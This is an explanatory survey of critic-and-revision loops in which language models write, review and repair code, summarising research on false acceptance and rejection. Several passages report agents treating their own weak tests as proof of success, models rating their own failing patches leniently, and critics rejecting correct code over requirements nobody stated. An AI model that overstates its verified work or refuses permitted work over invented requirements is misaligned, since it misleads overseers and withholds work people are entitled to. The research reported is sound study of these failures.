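# Critic and red-team revision loops for code and plans written by language models, and when they stop

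## What is a critic and revision loop?

A critic and revision loop is a procedure for improving code or plans written by a language model. One model produces a draft, a critic looks for faults in it, and the first model revises the draft to address them. The cycle repeats until the draft passes a check or the loop reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. Research papers also use the terms repair loop, verify-repair loop and iterative refinement for much the same procedure.

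A large language model generates text, and since code and plans are text, the same model can write a function, criticise it and rewrite it. Many models in these loops work as *agents*, meaning they act in steps and see the result of each step before choosing the next. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for the company's coding agent. At each step, the model either writes a final message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program around the model runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent can therefore run its own code and read the error message before anyone else sees the work, so a critic and revision loop often contains a smaller cycle of trying and fixing.

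### The four roles

The *artefact* is the code or plan under review. The *generator* is the model or agent that writes the artefact and later revises it. The *critic* is a model or agent that looks for faults and describes them; a critic that looks for ways an attacker could abuse the artefact is a *red-team reviewer*. A *round* is one critique followed by one revision. The *verifier* decides whether to accept the artefact, and it can be a test suite, another program, a model or a person. The *stopping rule* determines when the loop ends. Published stopping rules include much more than a fixed number of rounds. The rule has to cover the case in which the verifier never approves, so systems typically set a limit, or *budget*, in advance. Without one, a loop can oscillate, with each repair introducing the next fault (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026, *Is Three the Magic Number?*).

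A verifier gives a verdict, while a critic describes the problem in a way the generator can act on. One model often does both in a single answer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example in which a Claude Haiku model reviewed a faulty function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model rejected the function and showed that the call for 35 and 21 led to a call for 14 and 21, which then repeated endlessly with the same arguments. It also proposed moving the remainder to the other argument position. The edited function returned 7, the correct answer, and passed its tests.

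The loop doesn't need four separate systems. A coding agent working alone acts as generator, critic and verifier, and stops when it judges its work good enough. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten such agents on long series of programming requests and found that they treated a request as finished as soon as the code passed tests they had written themselves, although those tests sometimes overlooked an error.

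### One function, two rounds

Suppose the task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted, with each listed once. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes a ChatGPT draft that looks right. It finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line passes the sorted list through a *set*, a Python structure that holds each element once and keeps no order. The two rounds of criticism and revision that follow are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

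In the first round, the critic tests the function with two copies of the list [6, 8, 1]. The standard Python interpreter returns [8, 1, 6], and the critic reports the input, the wrong output and the last line as the source of the error. The generator rewrites the function as `sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)`. This fixes the order but drops the step that removed duplicates, so the verifier rejects the new version on a second check. In the second round, the critic points to the lists [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3], for which the function now returns 2 twice. The generator changes the function to `sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, which removes duplicates before sorting. The verifier reruns all its inputs, finds no errors and approves the function.

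| Version | [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | [2, 3] | [8, 1, 6], wrong | [2, 3] |
| First revision | [2, 3] | [1, 6, 8] | [2, 2, 3], wrong |
| Second revision | [2, 3] | [1, 6, 8] | [2, 3] |

Suppose the verifier has only inputs like those in the first column. It approves the draft at once, so the critic never runs and the faulty function ships. This happened to the real draft, which passed every test for its task in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. When Liu and colleagues expanded those tests about eighty-fold, the measured pass rates of the 26 models they examined fell by as much as 28.9%.

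A verifier with the first two columns correctly refuses the draft but then makes a worse mistake by approving the first revision, which has lost an ability the draft had. Programmers guard against this with *regression tests*, which pass before a change and must still pass after it. These tests protect only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

### Where the feedback comes from

The simplest way to get feedback is to have the same model reread its draft. This needs no test environment, but the model can easily keep the misunderstanding that caused the fault. A second model has different habits and may well catch what the first one missed if it looks at the evidence afresh. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes an agent that had to recover embossed text from a printer's movement instructions and wrote a capital Z instead of a lowercase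 one. The reviewing agent redrew the shapes from the original instructions, inspected the disputed letter and asked for only that letter to be changed.

*Execution feedback* is the information that comes from compiling or running the code, such as error messages and failed tests. It shows what the program did, which rereading the code cannot. Its value still depends a good deal on who wrote the tests. If an agent misreads the task and then writes its own tests, the tests can repeat the mistake, and the wrong code passes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took the first complete solutions from ten agents that work through a command line and compared the agents' own checks with the official grader's verdicts on the same solutions. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but detected 61% of the wrong solutions.

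Tests written by outsiders can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, taken from a benchmark of real software repairs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so many valid solutions failed with an import error.

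*Static analysis* checks code for known fault patterns without running it. It is fast and can cover parts of a program that no test reaches, but it finds only faults that match a pattern someone has described. A type checker would not flag the error in ChatGPT's draft, because the draft returns the correct type, a list of numbers, but in the wrong order.

A *formal checker* provides the strongest check because it proves that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. Liu and colleagues called this the ideal in 2023 but thought a general verifier of that kind was too hard to build, which is why benchmarks relied on tests. The proof also covers only what the specification states. If the specification for the example above required sorted common elements but omitted "each once", a formal checker would approve the first revision, and its proof would be valid.

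### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a faulty artefact and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. The two errors need to be measured separately, because a verifier can avoid one of them entirely by approving everything or rejecting everything.

How often models accept faulty programs or reject correct ones depends heavily on the material they review. Farrag had six current models review short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted defect. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta found much lower accuracy on changes to real software projects. Seven of their ten models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. This is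 most likely because each wrong implementation in the second study came from an agent that had already submitted it as finished, so the easy mistakes were gone before the reviewer saw it.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. These included requirements that the task never stated, a focus on extreme inputs, demands for speed that nobody had asked for, and unfounded worries about rounding. Such a reviewer might reject the finished list function because it does not handle a missing list.

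A false acceptance ends the loop, and later work builds on the fault. In Cuadron and Gupta's series of requests, agents that started from a broken code base failed about twice as often as agents that started from a clean one. A false rejection sends correct work back for another round of revision, which may break it. Farrag ran 406 fixes that reviewers had proposed for programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of the edited programs failed their tests or did not run. Cuadron and Gupta saw much less damage when they rejected correct submissions at random, with about 98% of the needless repair rounds leaving the work passing. Their agents could run the code and find nothing wrong, whereas Farrag's reviewers had no tools and had already settled on a particular fault.

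### Approval is not correctness

While a loop runs, it can observe whether the verifier approves an artefact, but not whether the artefact is correct for the task. Many approved artefacts can be wrong even when the verifier looks respectable. The agents in Luo and colleagues' study approved 90% of their correct solutions and, as noted above, caught 61% of the wrong ones, yet only 52% of the solutions they approved were correct. These averages suggest that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, so the agents approved nearly as many wrong solutions as correct ones.

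Repeated review widens the gap between approval and correctness, because a faulty artefact gets another chance at approval each time it comes back. If a reviewer accepts 77% of wrong implementations, the lower end of Cuadron and Gupta's lenient group, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of two successive wrong versions is about 95% (an illustrative calculation from their figure). *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst sequence, in which a verifier rejects a valid plan, the revision damages it, and the verifier accepts the damaged version. The log shows a rejection, a repair and an approval, just as it would for a successful run. Over many runs, the approval rate can keep rising while the share of valid plans falls.

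Experimenters get around this by keeping a stricter check outside the loop, usually a set of hidden tests, and treating its results as the truth. But this check is also a verifier and can be wrong. Farrag found that one benchmark's published checking code defined its tests but never called them, so 252 faulty programs passed. After an audit removed the bad labels it could find, counterexamples exposed defects in 79 more programs that the audit had accepted as correct. Correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rate for bare verdicts from 10.6% to 3.7%, because many of the rejections counted as reviewer mistakes had been right.

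### The first loops: Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 gave the loop its familiar form. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an output, wrote feedback on it, and revised it with the earlier versions and feedback still in the prompt. The loop stopped after four iterations, or earlier if the feedback contained a stop signal, and returned the last version.

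Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Some of the largest gains came on tasks such as dialogue replies, where people or GPT-4 picked the version they preferred, which is a less objective measure than whether code passes a test. On school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the critic. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Of 35 failures in code and mathematics that were checked by hand, only 6% came from the reviser misapplying good feedback. In the rest, the feedback had put the error in the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix.

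*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separated the roles and repeated the whole attempt in each loop. An "actor" made an attempt, an "evaluator" scored it, and a "self-reflection" model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong. The actor then tried again with that account in its memory, which held one to three entries. For code, the evaluator was a suite of up to six tests that the model had written itself.

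With GPT-4, the share of HumanEval problems solved in Python rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, and the share of 40 hard problems solved from the programming site LeetCode rose from 7.5% to 15.0%. Outside programming, Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 percentage points on tasks in a simulated household, using GPT-3, and 20 points on questions about Wikipedia articles, where they tested several GPT models. The Wikipedia result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the loop checked each attempt against the answer key before trying again.

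On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because of false acceptance. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop stopped too soon on each of them. Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems, where GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. Without the written reflections, the score returned to 60%. Without the tests, it fell to 52%, below the single draft, because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Later researchers questioned how far a model can correct itself without outside evidence.

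## How does a critic examine code and report faults?

A critic starts with whatever material the surrounding program puts in its prompt. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for companies that want to run the Codex reviewer on their own servers, shows this material in full. The reviewer examines a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. It receives a list of the changed files and a *diff*, which shows each added or deleted line with up to five unchanged lines on either side. It can open any other file in the project but can't edit any.

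Some critics get much less context, such as the models in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which saw only a written requirement and one function. A narrow view makes review fast, but a change can break code that the diff doesn't show. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its reviewer and reports that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it had only the diff.

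Permission to run code helps a critic only if it runs something that tests the fault it reports. Farrag gave 300 short programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which could run Python. The agent used commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the correction works, but it doesn't test the reported fault. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs and rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. Six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the correct programs in the same set, but the tools may not explain the gap because the models also differed.

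The Codex reviewer reports each finding in fixed fields: a short title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then gives an overall verdict of either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The format has no separate field for a fix. In its prompt, OpenAI tells the model to report only problems that the change introduced, and warns that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected.

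Anthropic's *code review* documentation shows a similar list for Claude. One finding, labeled "Important", is at line 142 of a file that manages user sessions, where refreshing a login token during logout can leave an old session active. Another, labeled "Nit", is about a function that returns 0 when its input is malformed. The generator can use the locations to find the faults and the severity labels to fix the most serious ones first.

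Asking a critic to explain its verdict or propose a fix also changes the verdict. When Farrag's six models had to explain a rejection, the share of correct programs they rejected rose from 10.6% to 14.0%, and when they also had to propose a fix, it reached 16.0%. With corrected labels, the share rose from 3.7% for a bare verdict to 5.9% for the longest prompt. But when the models rightly rejected a faulty program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to other models that graded them, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two strictest test suites. A revision loop should probably ask for explanations and fixes despite the extra false rejections, since a generator can't do much with a bare "no".

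### Critics that write comments

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., June 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to quote passages from a program and comment on what was wrong with each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT objected that an attacker could get around the check with a similarly named folder, and suggested a function that compares whole folder names.

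The training required programs with known faults, so the researchers paid contractors to create them. Each contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it during code review. The contractors could test their bugs against a critic model, and the researchers asked for bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

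The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on how completely it covered the serious problems, whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. A *reward model* learned to predict the overall ranking, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

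Because raters knew what the inserted bug was, they could tell at once which critiques had found it. Raters agreed less often about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on such critiques performed far worse. But knowing the bug helps a rater check only the claim about that bug. If the critic also makes an obscure claim about another line, the rater has to work out whether it is true, and a plausible false claim may well earn a good score.

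Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers could run the code and spent about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. The programs were short and the critic couldn't explore a project, so these results provide little evidence about reviewing a large code base.

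Google's coding agent Jules has had a critic since August 2025. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a first version that reads the finished patch and its description in a single pass, without tools. The critic comments on the patch but doesn't fix it. Jules revises the patch in response and can send it back until the critic has nothing left to flag. The comments don't retrain either model.

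One of Google's sample comments is a warning that a function's signature has changed but the code doesn't handle all the parameters. Another is a complaint that a correct algorithm's running time grows with the square of the input size. The second is useful if speed matters, but it triggers a needless revision if the task doesn't require speed. Google gave no accuracy figures for the critic.

### Critics that write a test

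A critic can confidently report a fault that doesn't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* sorted 4,190 of models' explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model reported faulty logic or a missing step, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. If a critic has to supply such an input, a computer can check the claim by running the program.

*RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, trains a generator and a critic against each other. The generator writes a program, and the critic proposes a test that the program is likely to fail. An external validator checks the test. If the program fails a valid test, the critic earns 1 point and the generator 0. If the program passes or the test is invalid, the critic earns nothing. The critic therefore can't earn the point by inventing a wrong expected answer, as long as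 the validator is right.

The mathematics starts from the fact that a correct program must pass every possible test. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if program $a$, written for task $s$, passes test $c$, and 0 if it fails. The program is correct only if the smallest value of $R$ over all tests is 1. Nobody can run all the tests, so the critic searches for the one that gives 0, while the generator tries to leave no such test to find:

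$$\max_{\text{generator}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

The experiments used two small Qwen coding models from 2024. The average score over several programming benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for the other. A rival method that trained on the results of a full test suite reached 52.3 and 55.9. *RLAC* ran 192,000 tests during training and the rival ran about 7.86 million, but the rival also trained on about eleven times as many problems. Dividing the published totals gives roughly 96 test runs per problem for *RLAC* and 357 for the rival.

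The critic has to keep learning as the generator trains. When *RLAC* froze its critic, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds of training, because the generator adapted to the critic's habits. The share stayed above 39% when the critic trained alongside the generator. The generator trained this way solved 93.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 92.1% for the one trained against a frozen critic, which is only two more problems out of 164. *RLAC* uses its critic only to train the generator, so these scores come from the generator working alone.

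In ReVeal, the critic is still there when the model is put to work. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, trained one model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise the program in light of the results. The loop ends when the program passes the model's own tests or the turns run out. The model earns one reward for code and another for tests:

- For each revision, the reward is the change in the share of the benchmark's tests that the program passes. A revision that breaks working code therefore loses points.
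- For each set of tests, the reward is the share that a known correct solution passes. A test with a wrong expected answer lowers it.

A model could earn the full second reward with trivial tests that every program passes, because those tests are also valid. Jin and colleagues partly counter this by also rewarding each set of tests for the improvement in the revision that follows. They don't apply the test reward to the turns in which the model writes code, so the model can't earn it by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

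During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the stronger of the two ReVeal models solved 36.9% of problems at its first attempt and 42.4% after 19 turns, although it had trained with at most three. Revision repaired 10.56% of the programs that were wrong at first and broke 0.18% of those that were right. That is very little damage, especially since the model has no correct solution to check its tests against after training. About one test in ten may be wrong, and a wrong test can reject a correct program, just as a wrong comment can.

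### Critics that judge a whole agent run

A coding agent leaves a long record of files opened, commands run and edits made. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model to read this record along with the task, write an analysis and decide whether the agent succeeded. Other trained critics for this job, such as the OpenHands critic, return only a score.

The training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and described what made the difference. A smaller Qwen model then learned from 10,390 of these annotated records. It was shown each attempt on its own because it would have only one to judge in use. In the second stage, the Qwen model judged more than 100,000 further records without annotations. It gained a point when its verdict matched the result of the project's unit tests and lost a point otherwise.

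Accuracy on 43,445 unseen records rose from 57% to 66% after the first training stage and to 78% after the second. About 66% of the records were successful, so a critic that approved everything would also score 66% (a calculation from the published counts). The untrained model came close to approving everything and identified only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. After the first stage, the model was no more accurate than a critic that approved everything, but it caught 62% of the failures. The second stage left that figure almost unchanged at 64% and mainly reduced wrongful rejections.

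On one of the three task sources, the final model's accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have scored by approving everything. All the records came from a single agent, and Hu and Chong haven't yet tested whether the model's analysis helps an agent repair a failed run.

### More faults caught, more false alarms

A critic that makes more claims finds more real faults but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues saw this throughout their work on CriticGPT, and built a way to adjust the balance. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it quoted, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which missed fewer faults but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. People who edited the model's critiques did better than the model alone with any size of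 bonus, because they deleted many of the false claims and kept most of the real faults.

The prompt can have the same effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on HumanEval programs. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the model accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. Farrag's newer models already caught almost every planted defect, so they had little room to catch more by rejecting more correct code.

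| Reviewer and prompt | Material | Correct work rejected | Faulty work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, verdict only | Short Python programs | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Five older models, explain and fix | Short Python programs | 60.7% | 7.9% |
| Six models from 2026, verdict only | Short Python and Java programs | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Six models from 2026, explain and fix | Short Python and Java programs | 16.0% | 0.8% |
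| Codex agent that could run code, explain and fix | HumanEval programs | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| SWE-Critix after both stages | Records of whole agent runs | 15% | 36% |

The first two rows are Farrag's averages of the results in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, based on the original labels, some of which were wrong. With the same labels and scoring, the newer models rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of correct programs, about a third as many as the older ones. Unlike the other rows, the last row shows far more missed faults than false alarms. Critics seem to find faults more easily in short programs with one planted defect than in work an agent has submitted as finished.

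False rejection rates also vary widely between models. With the verdict-only prompt in Farrag's study, they ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also cites Mahmud's *RTLReview-Bench* (2026), in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. A better critic can reject less correct work and also miss fewer faults, as GPT-5.1-Codex did compared with GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests.

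Models wrongly approve code and wrongly reject it for different reasons. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) examined wrong verdicts by hand in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. In the largest group of wrongful approvals, 37%, the model overlooked bad behaviour in the code, such as a missing check for empty values that the task had explicitly requested. In 19% of wrongful rejections, the model misread what a line of code does.

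Even a low rate of false alarms can make many of a critic's rejections wrong if most of the code it reads is correct. At Farrag's corrected rates for the longest prompt, 12.1% of rejections would fall on correct programs if 30 of every 100 programs were faulty, and 34.7% if only 10 were. A successful loop reduces the share of faulty programs, so the critic's complaints deserve less trust in later rounds than in early ones.

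Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth making. Let $p$ be the chance that the comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves if it is right, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of the comment is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the problem would take only 10 minutes to deal with later, even a comment that is certain to be right saves no time overall. This is why OpenAI's reviewer leaves out many small complaints that are true.

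How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who receives the comments. OpenAI accepts over-sensitive checks while training a model to write code, since no person has to read the false alarms. In a revision loop, the generator can often check a complaint easily by running the code.

The filter in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* automatically checks a critic's rejection of a program by running the original and the critic's fixed version on the same inputs. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. When Farrag repeated this with newer models, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections. The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

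### What the laboratories report from daily use

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

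In Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify the findings and rank them by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Of the pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 problems. Of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25.

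Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 52.7%, because the two measure different things. An author may ignore a true comment because the problem is too small to fix, and an engineer may dismiss a false one without marking it. Each product's real false-alarm rate probably lies between what the two measures would suggest.

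Neither figure shows how many faults the reviewers missed. OpenAI partly tested this by giving its reviewer code with problems already confirmed by people. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. As the researchers gave it fewer tokens, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test can't measure how many unnoticed faults the reviewer missed.

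### Why ExecuGraph gave its critic no veto

*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) uses six agents to plan, write, review, test, improve and explain a program. The reviewing agent lists the conditions the code should always satisfy, the ways it might fail and how severe the problems are. But the system accepts or rejects the program based only on the tests.

The team made the reviewer advisory because a confident but mistaken reviewer had suppressed correct code in an early version. Deekshith and colleagues also cite JudgeSense, a benchmark in which thirteen models judged the coherence of text. Depending on the model, between 8.5% and 61.3% of the verdicts changed when the researchers reworded the prompt without altering its meaning. ExecuGraph's reviewer also reads the code without the task description, so it has to guess what the program is for.

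Taking away the reviewer's veto removes one source of false rejection, but faulty tests can still reject correct code. The reviewer's comments could still help the generator after a failed test, though ExecuGraph doesn't use them that way. In the published algorithm, the generator bases each new attempt on the problem, the plan and the error output from the last run, and doesn't receive the review. Removing the reviewer left the pass rate on the study's 30 problems at 76.7%, as one would expect when no other agent receives its comments.

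## Does it matter which model does the criticising?

The critic in a revision loop can be the generator itself, reviewing its work in the same conversation. It can also be the same model in a fresh conversation, a different model, or one of several agents that review each other's work. Each step away from the generator adds cost or complexity, so it matters how many more faults the critic catches.

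### The generator reviews its own answer

Self-Refine and Reflexion had both reported gains from self-criticism. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model gets no outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with its own criticism in its context.

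The 2023 models mostly got worse when asked to find problems in their answers. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly in mathematics, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but it dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, and the request to find problems probably pushed the model towards them. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

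Huang and colleagues give two reasons why earlier papers found gains from revision. Some loops, like Reflexion's on the Wikipedia questions, used the answer key to decide when to stop, so revision could never damage a correct answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same mathematics problems. Other experiments put information in the feedback prompt that the first prompt lacked. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, a single draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

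Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five of them tasks where a second pass seemed likely to help. The largest gains came on SAT puzzles, where the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the five models, the second pass removed an average of 66% of the errors. On very hard multiple-choice exam questions, the gains were between 1 and 7 percentage points, and only two of the five were statistically significant.

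The difference is clearer in the repair and damage rates, which can be calculated from the published shares. On the SAT puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about 74% of its wrong answers and damaged none of the right ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it repaired about 20% and damaged about 38%. Its accuracy there fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it had many more wrong answers to repair than right ones to damage.

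Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate each type of BBEH task for how easily an answer can be checked. The average gain from revision tended to be larger for types rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision failed for a different reason in Codenames, a word game where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The study didn't cover writing code, which is probably closer to a SAT puzzle than to an exam question when the model can run good tests, but may not be when the model can only reread the program.

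### The same error in someone else's message

A model that leaves its own error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. A Llama model ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own answer, but corrected it to 2 when it was in the user's message.

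The *blind spot* is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's but 42.7% of the time when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models and three sets of problems, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

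All 14 were models that answer without first reasoning at length. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, which means they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about coding agents built on reasoning models.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well, at about 61% and 60%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example in the usual collections of example answers contains no such word, since people prefer polished answers to ones that stop and change course. Examples written by reasoning models contain many. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

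These figures come from planted errors, and natural ones are harder to correct. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made on their own and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. A model that makes an error because it doesn't know better will not catch it just because the error seems to come from someone else.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches for real software projects and rate them for correctness from 0 to 10. In a fresh conversation, the model rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings of failing patches rose most, which is the most harmful error in a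 revision loop because it leads the loop to accept broken patches. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, so reasoning models may be less immune than Tsui's results suggest.

### The same model in a fresh conversation

If a model judges its work more leniently in the conversation where it wrote it, an obvious remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for a review there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 artefacts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a function for counting business days that treated Saturday as a working day.

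Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each artefact three times under each of four conditions. The table shows the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, the share of planted errors found, and the F1 score, which combines the two.

| Reviewer | Reports that were right | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
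| Fresh conversation, artefact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

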